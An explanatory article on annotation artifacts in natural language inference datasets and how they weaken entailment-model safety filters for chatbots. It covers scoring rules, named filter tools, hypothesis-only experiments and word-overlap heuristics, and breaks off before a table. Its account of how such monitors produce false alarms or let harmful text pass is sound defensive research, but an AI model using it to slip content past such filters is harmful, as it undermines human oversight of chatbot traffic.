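# Annotation artifacts in entailment datasets and their effect on safety filters built from entailment models

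## Natural language inference and how it is used as a safety filter

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails a second text, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the pair is neutral. Researchers devised the task to measure how well computers understand language. Since about 2019, developers have also used NLI models as general-purpose classifiers. Some of these now check messages between a chatbot and its users and flag hate speech, banned subjects or hidden instructions.

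The datasets that train NLI models contain annotation artifacts. These are patterns, left by the way people made the dataset, that predict the right label without the reasoning the task should test. A model that relies on such a pattern has learned a shortcut, so it can score well on the dataset and still fail on text where the pattern doesn't hold. If the same model is then used as a safety filter, it may still rely on the shortcut. How much harm this does depends partly on how the filter turns the model's output into a decision to block.

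### The task and its main datasets

The premise "A nurse gives a child an injection in a clinic" entails "A child is receiving medical care" and contradicts "The clinic is empty." It is neutral towards "The child is afraid of needles", which may well be true but does not follow from the premise. Entailment here is looser than in logic, since it requires only that an ordinary reader would draw the conclusion.

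Two large datasets dominate the field. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Samuel Bowman and colleagues released in 2015, has about 570,000 pairs and uses photo captions as premises. MultiNLI followed in 2018 and takes its premises from a wider range of speech and writing. Laurer's *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli* gives its size as 392,702 pairs. Many of the artifacts in both datasets arose because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses following instructions.

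An NLI model takes the premise and the hypothesis together and returns three raw scores, for entailment, neutral and contradiction. To turn these into probabilities, software usually applies a softmax, which raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three results, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one.

### From inference to classification

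Zero-shot classification means sorting text, such as a company's messages, into categories for which there are no labelled examples. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, started from how people do this. A person asks whether the text is about sport, for example, and checks the text for the answer. An NLI model can do the checking if someone phrases the category as a statement. The procedure has four steps.

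1. The text to classify becomes the premise.
2. A template turns each label into a hypothesis. For topics the template was "this text is about ?", for emotions "this text expresses ?", and for reports from disaster areas "The people there need ?", with the label in place of the question mark.
3. The NLI model judges the text against each hypothesis in turn.
4. A label applies if the model's answer is entailment. Where only one label can be right, the one with the highest probability wins.

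Yin and colleagues filled the templates in two ways, with the label's name and with its dictionary definition, and accepted a label if the model classified either version as entailment. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, separately on three entailment datasets, MultiNLI, FEVER (which pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia) and RTE (a smaller and older collection). They merged neutral with contradiction, leaving two answers, entailment and non-entailment. They did not train the models on any examples from the classification tasks. Topic scores below are the percentage of correct answers when choosing among ten topics. The other columns use F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a classifier flags the wrong items or misses the right ones.

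| Method | Topic | Emotion | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 10.0 | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| Similarity of word vectors | 35.7 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| BERT trained on Wikipedia categories | 52.1 | 21.2 | 27.7 |
| Entailment model, MultiNLI | 37.9 | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Entailment model, FEVER | 40.1 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| Entailment model, RTE | 43.8 | 12.6 | 37.2 |
| The three entailment models together | 45.7 | 25.2 | 38.0 |

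The idea worked modestly. The MultiNLI model barely beat a crude comparison of word vectors on topics and did slightly worse on situations. Its clear gain was on emotions, where the words of the text seldom resemble the label. NLI training also helped when some labels had training examples. After training on five of the ten topics, plain BERT got 44.3% right on the other five, while BERT trained first on MultiNLI got 52.1%.

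The RTE model's score on topics depended heavily on wording, falling from 44.9% with the label's name in the template to 14.5% with the dictionary definition alone. Among the situations, the model did well on "water", "shelter" and "food" but badly on "evacuation" and "regime change". Yin and colleagues attribute this partly to how often each label occurs and partly to common words being easier to match to the text. The second explanation is a little worrying because matching words is different from drawing an inference.

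### Two scoring rules

Most developers who use this method today do so through a software tool from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly available models. The tool departs from Yin and colleagues in how it treats the neutral answer. The model card for Facebook's *bart-large-mnli*, a widely used model with MultiNLI training, gives the code. For a label $c$, write $E_c$, $N_c$ and $C_c$ for the raw scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction. The code throws $N_c$ away and takes a softmax over the other two:

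$$p(c)=\frac{e^{E_c}}{e^{E_c}+e^{C_c}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(E_c-C_c)}}$$

The result depends only on the margin, $E_c-C_c$, which is the raw score for entailment minus the raw score for contradiction. A threshold of 0.5 on $p(c)$ corresponds to a margin of zero, and a threshold of 0.9 to a margin of about 2.2.

Suppose the text is "My grandfather never told us what he did in the war", the hypothesis is "This text is about violence", and the model returns scores of 1.0 for entailment, 4.0 for neutral and −1.0 for contradiction. A softmax over all three gives entailment a probability of 0.05 and neutral 0.95. Without neutral, the margin is 2.0 and $p$ is 0.88, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the sentence even though neutral has by far the highest score. A shortcut can therefore cause a false alarm, which is harmless text that the filter flags, just by pushing the entailment score above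 the contradiction score, even if the model is not confident of entailment. A shortcut that raises the contradiction score can cause a miss, which is harmful text that the filter passes.

The second rule makes the labels compete. It ignores both neutral and contradiction, and takes a softmax of the entailment scores across all the labels:

$$q(c)=\frac{e^{E_c}}{\sum_j e^{E_j}}$$

Suppose the labels are violence, cooking and sport, and the text "He threw a chair at the bartender" gets entailment scores of 1.0, −1.0 and −2.0. The rule then gives violence 0.844, cooking 0.114 and sport 0.042. "The museum closes at five" fits none of the labels, and its entailment scores are much lower, at −3.0, −5.0 and −6.0. But the differences between the scores are the same, so violence again gets 0.844. The rule ranks the labels but doesn't show whether any of them fits. With only two labels, the higher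 one always gets at least 0.5, so an operator who lists two banned subjects, adds no harmless alternative and sets the threshold at 0.5 will block practically everything.

The sample outputs on Facebook's model card show how much the scoring rules can differ on real text. For the sentence "one day I will see the world", when travel, cooking and dancing compete for a total score of 1, travel gets 0.994 and the others get almost nothing. When each label is scored separately and exploration is added to the list, travel gets 0.995 and exploration gets 0.938. Both labels are reasonable, but under competition they would have had to split the total.

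The number of labels can change the scoring rule without the operator noticing. In *Binary classification*, a Hugging Face discussion, aarabil asked whether a yes-or-no question about dogs needs one label or two, "dogs" and "not dogs". The reply was that a single label returns only its own entailment score, while two labels are scored against each other by default. The code in RubyDoc.info's *Informers::ZeroShotClassificationPipeline*, a Ruby version of the tool, likewise applies the entailment-against-contradiction rule whenever there is a single label. It also covers models with only two outputs, where "not entailment" replaces contradiction. For those models the opposing score includes neutral, as it did for Yin and colleagues, and the problem with the grandfather sentence is less severe.

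A filter with one rule to enforce, such as "This text contains hate speech", therefore normally uses the margin. This method is harder to get right. In *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification*, a Hugging Face forum thread, a user complained that many scores were above 0.9 when the tool scored labels independently. A reply said that this sometimes happens, that picking the best of several labels is much easier than judging each on its name alone, and that users should try examples to find a threshold that works.

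### Filters in use

An entailment filter is a safety filter that gives an NLI model a text and a statement about what the text contains, then acts on the resulting score. Several such filters are in use.

LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit from the security company Protect AI, includes a scanner named BanTopics that checks a language model's prompts and answers for a list of subjects, such as violence or religion. The usage example in Protect AI's *Ban Topics Scanner* sets the threshold at 0.5. The model behind the scanner changed several times. According to Protect AI's *Changelog*, in October 2023 it was a version of DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model, whose name lists MultiNLI and FEVER among its training sets. Two generations of a DeBERTa model made for zero-shot classification followed within a few months, and in April 2024 the scanner gained support for newer ones. The toolkit's last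 release was in May 2025, and its code repository closed on 9 July 2026, according to Ben in *LLM Guard Is Archived*. The package still installs, as Cankurt points out in *LLM Guard*, but neither the code nor Protect AI's models for it are maintained any more, so existing users will keep any shortcuts those models have.

Guardrails AI, which Cankurt recommends as a maintained alternative, offers two filters of the same type. Guardrails AI's *Restrict To Topic* (2024) keeps a chatbot on permitted subjects and away from forbidden ones. Its default model is bart-large-mnli and its default threshold is 0.5. The entailment model is on by default, with a language model as a fallback, which is OpenAI's older gpt-3.5-turbo unless the developer changes it. The documentation's examples turn the entailment model off, so a developer who copies them doesn't run one. Guardrails AI's *Sensitive Topic* (2024)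 has the same default model and threshold. Its default list of subjects seems intended for people with trauma, and includes "loud noises", "being ignored" and "violence in the news". The filter gives the model only these labels, which are probably not enough for a model trained to judge sentence pairs to determine what counts as "being ignored".

*CrossingGuard-NLI* (2025), an article that a developer with the username dleemiller published on Hugging Face in November of that year, describes a newer family of models built for this purpose. The operator writes a rule as a full sentence, such as "The prompt requests information about a corporate executive incident at a public event", and the model judges each prompt against it. The article's code keeps all three labels in the softmax. On a request for gossip about a chief executive caught on camera at a concert, that rule scored 99.9% for entailment;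 on an unrelated business message it scored 99.7% for contradiction. (One might have expected neutral for the second. A message about data pipelines doesn't request the information, so contradiction is defensible, but it shows how blurred the boundary becomes once the hypothesis is about what a prompt does.)

CrossingGuard also differs in its training. The developer took prompts from existing safety datasets and had language models write three hypotheses for each, one per label. An existing NLI model helped score these hypotheses, and the process penalised any that were too easy. For the labels, the developer compared a general NLI model's answers with those of a larger language model and passed the disagreements, about a quarter of cases, to a third model. Penalising easy examples probably removes some shortcuts, but using an older NLI model to help set the labels could reintroduce others.

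Some entailment filters, such as SONAR, also target prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in text an AI system will read, in order to divert it from its user's task. It is harder to say how common entailment filters are in commercial products. Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* describes a service that scores prompts against up to twenty subjects, each described by the customer in a short phrase. Cloudflare calls the model a zero-shot classifier, a term that covers entailment models and several other kinds.

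### What a user wants and what a user is up to

"Intent detection" refers to two different jobs. The older one is to recognise what a user wants done, so that software can do it or send the request to the right place. Yin and colleagues mention bank customers' requests as an application. The CrossingGuard article gives scores for the sentence "Can you put on some Andrew Hill for me?" against four possible actions. "The user wants to play music or audio content" scores 99.8%, which is right, as Hill was a jazz pianist. But "The user wants to send a message or communicate with someone" scores 71.0%. The developer guesses that this is because "put on" followed by a person's name is common in talk about communication. An assistant that picks the highest score would still play the music, but a filter that tests each statement against a threshold of 0.5 would flag both.

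The filter's other job is to recognise a harmful purpose. A first step is to separate asking for something from merely mentioning it, and the wording of the hypothesis helps with this. In Cloudflare's example, the hypothesis "financial advice" matches both "Should I invest my savings in index funds?" and "Our finance team just finished the Q3 report." The hypothesis "seeking financial advice" matches only the first.

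But a request doesn't always reveal its purpose. A question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix reads the same whether it comes from a worried parent or from a poisoner trying to sound like one. When the text leaves the purpose open, the correct NLI label for "The user wants to hurt someone" is neutral. A filter that uses only the margin between the entailment and contradiction scores discards that label and must decide between two labels that the text doesn't support. Shortcuts are likely to affect the decision most in these cases. Because someone who wants to hear Andrew Hill has no such reason to disguise the request, good results at sorting customer requests are weak evidence that an entailment model can spot bad intentions.

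### Why developers still choose small entailment models

Large language models can do the same classification and usually handle context better. Entailment models are attractive mostly for practical reasons. Adding a rule takes one sentence, without collecting a dataset or training a model. The CrossingGuard article presents this as the main advantage, since moderators often have to react to events within hours. The models are also small enough to check every message on ordinary hardware. Protect AI measured an average of 416 milliseconds per check for BanTopics on a standard cloud server and 22 milliseconds on a graphics processor with optimised software.

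*Keeping a chatbot on topic*, a lesson from the online school DeepLearning.AI, compares an entailment model, again bart-large-mnli, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The instructor builds a filter to stop a pizzeria's chatbot from discussing trucks, and uses each model to classify the sentence "Chick-fil-A is closed on Sundays" ten times. GPT-4o-mini returned "food" nine times and once added "business". The entailment model produced identical scores every time, with 0.672 for food, 0.179 for business and 0.027 for politics. The ten runs took about 30 seconds with OpenAI's service. The entailment model took a few seconds on a laptop, but about five minutes on the course's limited processors. The lesson adds that a local model keeps users' messages away from third parties and has no rate limits.

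These are real advantages, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. A restaurant's opening days are arguably a business matter, and with a threshold of 0.5 the entailment model would miss that on every run. Guardrails AI acknowledges the loss of accuracy. In its experiments with the Sensitive Topic filter, falling back to a language model raised accuracy by 15% and, at worst, more than doubled the waiting time. As Guardrails AI describes it, the fallback applies only when the entailment model scores below 0.5, so the language model rechecks possible misses but not false alarms.

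Speed is also a weaker reason to use an entailment filter than it once was. Guard models, which are classifiers trained directly on examples labelled safe or unsafe, used to be mostly large language models, but developers now make compact ones about the same size as entailment models. The entailment filter still has the advantage that anyone can write its rule in a sentence and change it the same afternoon, but applying such rules is difficult for a model trained on photo captions and hypotheses written by crowd workers.

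## Hypotheses that give away their own label

Many of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI settled on a few easy ways to write them, so a program can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

### The writing task

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explain in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* how they made SNLI. They recruited about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. These became the entailed, neutral and contradictory hypotheses, with the original caption as their premise.

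For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave workers the examples "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false).

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) gave 387 workers nearly the same task to build MultiNLI, the dataset described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. The premises came from ten kinds of text, including phone calls, travel guides and government reports. The instructions had five versions, with examples to suit each kind of text.

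Nothing in the task rewarded variety. SNLI's help page warned workers not to reuse one sentence for many captions, which a few had done, but they could still reuse the same trick. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, worked out what the tricks were. (Bowman, who had led the work on SNLI, was one of the colleagues.)

To write a true sentence, workers tended to make the premise vaguer. They replaced "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors". They also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and often left out a person's gender. To write a sentence that might be true, they added something the premise didn't mention, such as a modifier ("tall", "sad", "favorite"), a cause or a purpose. One premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the worker's neutral hypothesis was that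 she was doing it "to help provide for her family". To write a false sentence, many workers used "nobody", "no" or "never". Others wrote that the people were asleep, which contradicts almost any activity, or replaced a dog in the premise with a cat.

The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. In SNLI, 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven words or fewer, and half of all hypotheses with at least twelve words are neutral.

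The example in SNLI's instructions seems to have primed the workers. Its true sentence uses "animals" and "outdoors" and drops the number of dogs, and its neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". All of these became common patterns in the dataset. The evidence is circumstantial, since Gururangan and colleagues didn't repeat the task with a different example, and some cues, such as "instrument", aren't in the example.

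Some of the cues are very strong. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted pairs of adjacent words in SNLI's training data and found that "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. "At home" occurs 1,848 times, 93% of them in contradictions, presumably because most of the photos show people away from home. MultiNLI has similar but weaker cues. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, found that "There are no" goes with contradiction 92% of the time, while the best single words for predicting entailment are right only about 55% of the time. Negation is therefore the most worrying cue for filters built from MultiNLI models.

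To check their data, Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each of about 57,000 pairs, and in 98% of cases at least three of the five labels agreed. But this kind of check can't find artifacts, because every label can be right even if some words appear mostly under one label. "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict a caption about a boy in a pool, however often "nobody" appears in other contradictions.

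### Guessing without the premise

A hypothesis-only model is a classifier that predicts the NLI label without seeing the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained one with fastText, a simple program that uses only the words and pairs of adjacent words in a text. It got 67.0% right on SNLI. On MultiNLI it got 53.9% on the matched test set, which has the same kinds of text as the training data, and 52.3% on the mismatched set, which has other kinds. Always choosing the most common label gets about 35% on each.

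Gururangan and colleagues conclude that artifacts are enough to classify two thirds of SNLI and more than half of MultiNLI. This slightly overstates the effect, because some of the correct answers are luck. If the classifier identified some labels from artifacts and guessed at random among the three labels for the rest, its 67.0% score on SNLI would mean that it identified about half of the labels from artifacts. The share for MultiNLI would be about 31%. Both shares are still large for a task that is supposed to be impossible without the premise.

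Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into Easy examples, which fastText classified correctly without the premise, and Hard examples, which it got wrong. They tested three leading NLI models of the time, giving each one both the premise and the hypothesis. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the MultiNLI scores are for the matched set.

| Model | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI, Easy | MultiNLI, Hard |
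|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4 | 69.4 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 92.6 | 71.3 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 93.4 | 72.7 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

All three models did far worse on the Hard examples, though still much better than chance. Later models narrowed the gap. On the same Hard part of SNLI, Liu and colleagues found that BERT got 80.3% and RoBERTa, a model of the same type with more training, got 82.7%. They also built a tougher test from hypotheses in which every telltale phrase points to the wrong label. RoBERTa got 75.8% on the SNLI examples in this test, compared with 98.9% where the phrases point to the right label.

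The gap between a model's Easy and Hard scores may not be due entirely to reliance on artifacts, because Hard examples may be more difficult for other reasons. *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) reports results on samples of fewer than 300 hypotheses from each part of SNLI. RoBERTa scored 98.9% on Easy and 83.1% on Hard, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, scored 96.3% and 85.6%. GPT-4o may have learned SNLI's artifacts from its training data, but a simpler explanation for much of its gap is that the Hard examples include more subtle inferences and more doubtful labels.

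### Finding the words responsible

Gururangan and colleagues found the telltale words with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word $w$ and a label $l$ occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,l)=\log\frac{p(w,l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}$$

Suppose a dataset has 9,000 hypotheses, 3,000 for each label, and "outdoors" appears in 100 of them, of which 80 are entailed. Then $p(w,l)$ is 80/9,000, $p(w)$ is 100/9,000 and $p(l)$ is 1/3. The fraction is 2.4, so the word and the label occur together 2.4 times as often as they would by chance. The natural logarithm of 2.4 is 0.88. The table shows the same calculation for three more words, each with the label it occurs with most often. All the counts are invented.

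| Word | Entailed | Neutral | Contradictory | PMI | PMI after adding 100 | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| outdoors | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 9.9 |
| nobody | 0 | 0 | 40 | 1.10 | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| unicycle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| to | 900 | 1,200 | 900 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 7.7 |

Plain PMI overrates rare words. "Unicycle" appears once, so it has only one label and ties with "nobody" for the highest score. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before calculating PMI, which gives "unicycle" counts of 100, 100 and 101 across the three labels and reduces its score to almost nothing. The number 100 is arbitrary, however, and "to" still looks harmless by the adjusted score.

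Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced PMI with a standard statistical test. If a word gave no information about the label, each of the three labels would have a share of $p_0=1/3$ among the hypotheses containing it. For a word that occurs $n$ times, with a share $\hat p$ for one label, the test calculates

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The result, *z*, is the number of standard errors between the observed share and one third. In the invented table, "to" is neutral only 40% of the time, but with 3,000 occurrences that is very unlikely to be chance, and its *z* is 7.7. Gardner and colleagues were testing 28,000 words at once, so they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a *z* of about 5. Of the four words in the table, only "unicycle" doesn't reach it.

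In SNLI, many more words exceed the threshold than the earlier lists suggested, including ordinary words that few people would have suspected. "For" and "to", which often introduce a purpose, have the highest *z* for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment.

The test rests on the bold claim that every correlation between a single word and a label in a language-understanding task is spurious. Gardner and colleagues give the example of "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually signals praise, but it can be sarcastic or follow a "not", so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. In a dataset that measures understanding, no single word should therefore help predict the label.

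They also show why datasets made by people are unlikely to meet this standard. Suppose a task has two labels, and a word is equally common under both. When people think of an example with the word and the second label, they discard it with probability $r$ and think of another. For every 100 examples with the word that they think of under each label, they keep all 100 with the first label and $100(1-r)$ with the second. The first label's share is $1/(2-r)$, which is 50% with no bias and 67% if people discard half. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change that share, but it makes the bias easier to detect, for a statistical test and presumably for a model.

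The claim is reasonable as a definition of a good test of understanding. It is less convincing as advice for someone who just wants accurate answers, and Gardner and colleagues accept that a practical sentiment classifier benefits from the correlation between "amazing" and praise.

Gardner and colleagues also checked whether models pick up these correlations between single words and labels. They gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time, with nothing else in either sentence, and compared the 50 words with the highest *z* for each label with the 50 lowest. The high-*z* words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they point out, so a word's influence in a real sentence could be different.

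### Ten datasets

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural hypothesis-only model on each of ten datasets. People wrote the hypotheses in two of the datasets and judged existing pairs in five, while software converted data from other language tasks to make the remaining three. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

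| Dataset | Origin | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote hypotheses | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | People wrote hypotheses | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SciTail | People judged pairs | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | People judged pairs | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SICK | People judged pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | People judged pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | People judged pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 |
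| SPR | Converted | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | Converted | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | Converted | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The model beat the most common label on six of the ten. Its gains over that baseline were by far the largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, which fits the idea that artifacts come mainly from the writing task. But its gains on other datasets show that artifacts have other sources too. FN+ makes its hypotheses by swapping one word of the premise for another, and a bad swap often makes the sentence ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations". The model seems to use grammaticality as a cue. In a sample of 50 hypotheses that it correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed.

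In SPR, by contrast, the hypothesis-only model could often judge statements such as "Experts were sentient" from general knowledge, since experts are sentient and campaigns aren't. It scored 86.6%, while the best published result for models that read the premise was 80.6%. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this from the other cues. A model that uses facts about the world isn't exploiting an accident of the dataset, although it still isn't inferring anything from a premise.

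### When language models write the hypotheses

Developers increasingly use language models instead of crowd workers to write training data. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested whether this removes the artifacts. They gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B, and had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. They then trained hypothesis-only versions of BERT on the generated data.

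The artifacts were stronger in hypotheses written by language models than in those written by people. Given only the hypothesis, BERT predicted the correct label for 72% of the human hypotheses, 86% of Mistral's, 91% of Llama's and 96% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of all those it wrote. Its labels were still at least as accurate as the crowd workers'. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300 pairs, and with 92.7% of SNLI's.

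The machine-written cues also resemble the human ones. A model trained on the human hypotheses labeled 88% of GPT-4's correctly, which is better than it did on new human hypotheses. Some of the cues came from the instructions. "There" signaled entailment in GPT-4's data, "catch" signaled neutral in Llama's, and "couch" signaled contradiction in Mistral's. All three words appear in the instructions' example about the dogs, which makes it more plausible that the same example primed the crowd workers.

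These language models are old, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately used their output unfiltered. Newer models with better instructions might well vary their sentences more, but developers can't assume they will. They therefore have good reason to penalise easy hypotheses, as CrossingGuard's developer did.

Recent measurements on SNLI are in line with the old ones. Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-small, a compact model, and got 61.6% accuracy without the premise and 89.4% with it. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, used the same model but reports its hypothesis-only accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. Both figures are well above chance, but the discrepancy makes it hard to conclude more than that from them.

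*SEA-NLI* (2026) is an apparent exception. It introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures and reports that two large Gemma models got F1 scores between 21% and 29% when given only the hypothesis, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. With the premise they got 77% to 88%. The paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. However, the models seem to have answered from a prompt, without training on the dataset's hypotheses, so they could not have learned patterns peculiar to it. The low scores could also come from answering "neutral" often, which is sensible when there is no premise. If the labels are balanced, a model that always answers "neutral" has an average F1 of only about 17%. A classifier trained on the hypotheses would be a better test.

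### Does the model actually guess?

None of this proves that an ordinary NLI model, which sees both sentences, ignores the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare training a model on such datasets to teaching a person from examples that make cheating possible. A student who sees only half of each example has to cheat, but one who sees the whole example may still learn to do the task properly.

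To test whether a model judges by the hypothesis alone, Srikanth and Rudinger took SNLI examples that a simpler model had solved, in most cases probably with the help of artifacts, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted the original premise, in which the girl walked the ox in a green field. In the new premise, she rides it across the Sahara. A model that judges by the hypothesis alone would give the same answer both times. They made 50 such changes for each combination of old and new label, and tested a version of RoBERTa that gets 91% on the ordinary test.

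| Old label | New label | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |

The average is 73%, so the model clearly uses the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning sign and not proof of a fault, which seems right. But they also say that accuracy was consistently above 70%, which is not true of the last row. When a hypothesis looked neutral and the new premise made it true, the model was wrong more than half the time.

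Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, got a less reassuring result with a different test. They took examples that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the correct label should become neutral. They checked 50 MultiNLI pairs by hand and found that the label should have changed in all of them.

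When the premise became irrelevant, models trained on MultiNLI changed their answer only 47% to 82% of the time. For DeBERTa, the family behind several of the filters described earlier, the figure was 79% for the base version and 69% for the large version, even though the large version scores 91% on the ordinary MultiNLI test.

When the premise was replaced with a random one, the predictions of models trained on the small RTE dataset, where hypothesis-only models do little better than chance, changed at least 97% of the time. Elazar and colleagues take this as evidence that the difference from MultiNLI models comes from the training data. Part of the difference may come from the labels, though. RTE has no separate label for contradiction, so its models only had to stop predicting "entailment". A MultiNLI model also had to distinguish an irrelevant premise from a contradictory one, and that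 boundary is often blurred. A model that merely matches words between the two sentences would also pass the test easily, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. The test doesn't work for SNLI, because its captions are so alike that a random one often contradicts the hypothesis.

Ignatev and colleagues replaced every SNLI premise with "Something is happening". RoBERTa still gave the original label for 51.4% of the Easy hypotheses, compared with 28.1% of the Hard ones. Since the premise was the same every time, the difference must come from the hypotheses.

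These models seem to use the premise when it determines the label and to rely on the hypothesis's wording when it doesn't, which would reconcile the three experiments. Srikanth and Rudinger wrote premises that bear directly on the hypothesis, and the model's predictions mostly followed them. In the other two experiments, the premise was irrelevant or empty, and the models often relied on the hypothesis. If this explanation is right, filters are more vulnerable to artifacts than ordinary test scores suggest, because most of the messages they check have nothing to do with the banned subject.

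### Valid cues, and the trouble with deleting them

Some of these cues reflect real inferences. A dog is an animal, so "There are animals outdoors" follows from a caption about dogs in a field, and a model should learn that. Gururangan and colleagues make the same point, and argue that the fault is in the mix of examples because artifacts don't make any single example wrong.

The valid inference and the shortcut are different rules, though they agree on most of SNLI. The valid rule is that a dog is an animal, and applying it requires reading the premise. The shortcut is that a hypothesis containing "animals" is probably entailed. Given the premise "A lorry is parked in a field", the valid rule does not support "There are animals outdoors", but the shortcut still favours entailment. Training on a dataset where the two rules nearly always agree does little to make a model learn the valid one.

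Deleting the Easy examples from the training data to remove artifacts can create new ones. In SNLI, 84% of the hypotheses containing "no" that Poliak and colleagues counted were contradictions. Deleting all of those would leave "no" only in entailed or neutral hypotheses, and a model could then learn that "no" rules out contradiction, which would be a worse rule than associating "no" with contradiction.

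Deletion also removes examples that teach a model useful facts, such as that dogs are animals. Liu and colleagues removed every SNLI training example containing a phrase that pointed to one label more than half the time, which left only 4% of the data. ESIM trained on the remaining data scored 53.8% on their hard examples, compared with 48.9% when trained on a random sample of the same size, but its score on their easy examples was 62.5% instead of 94.6%.

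Gentler filtering can do better. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that other researchers had built from examples that were ambiguous for a model during training. Far fewer words exceeded the threshold in this subset than in a random sample of the same size. But they warn that filtering can remove an extreme word like "nobody" almost completely, so a model never learns what it means. Gururangan and colleagues would prefer to keep the cues and balance them across the labels, for example by adding premises that make "Nobody is in the pool" true.

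## Word overlap mistaken for entailment

A model can predict entailment by checking whether the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, without using the premise's meaning. A hypothesis-only model can't reveal this shortcut, because measuring word overlap requires both sentences.

### Three nested rules

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, proposed that NLI models learn three rules of this type. Under the lexical-overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made of its own words, in any order. The subsequence heuristic also requires the words to be next to each other in the premise and in the same order. The constituent heuristic adds the requirement that they form a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

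| Heuristic | Where it succeeds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

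The lexical-overlap heuristic fails on the example about the doctors and the lawyer because it ignores who visited whom. "The lawyer danced" appears word for word in its premise, but there it was the senator who danced, and "near the lawyer" only identifies which senator. "The actor slept" is a complete clause in its premise, but it follows "if", so the premise doesn't assert that the actor slept.

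### Why the training data favours these rules

McCoy and colleagues counted the pairs in MultiNLI's training data that fit each heuristic. A pair supports the heuristic if its correct label is entailment and contradicts it otherwise. Because the heuristics are nested, the first row of the table includes the pairs in the second, and the second includes those in the third.

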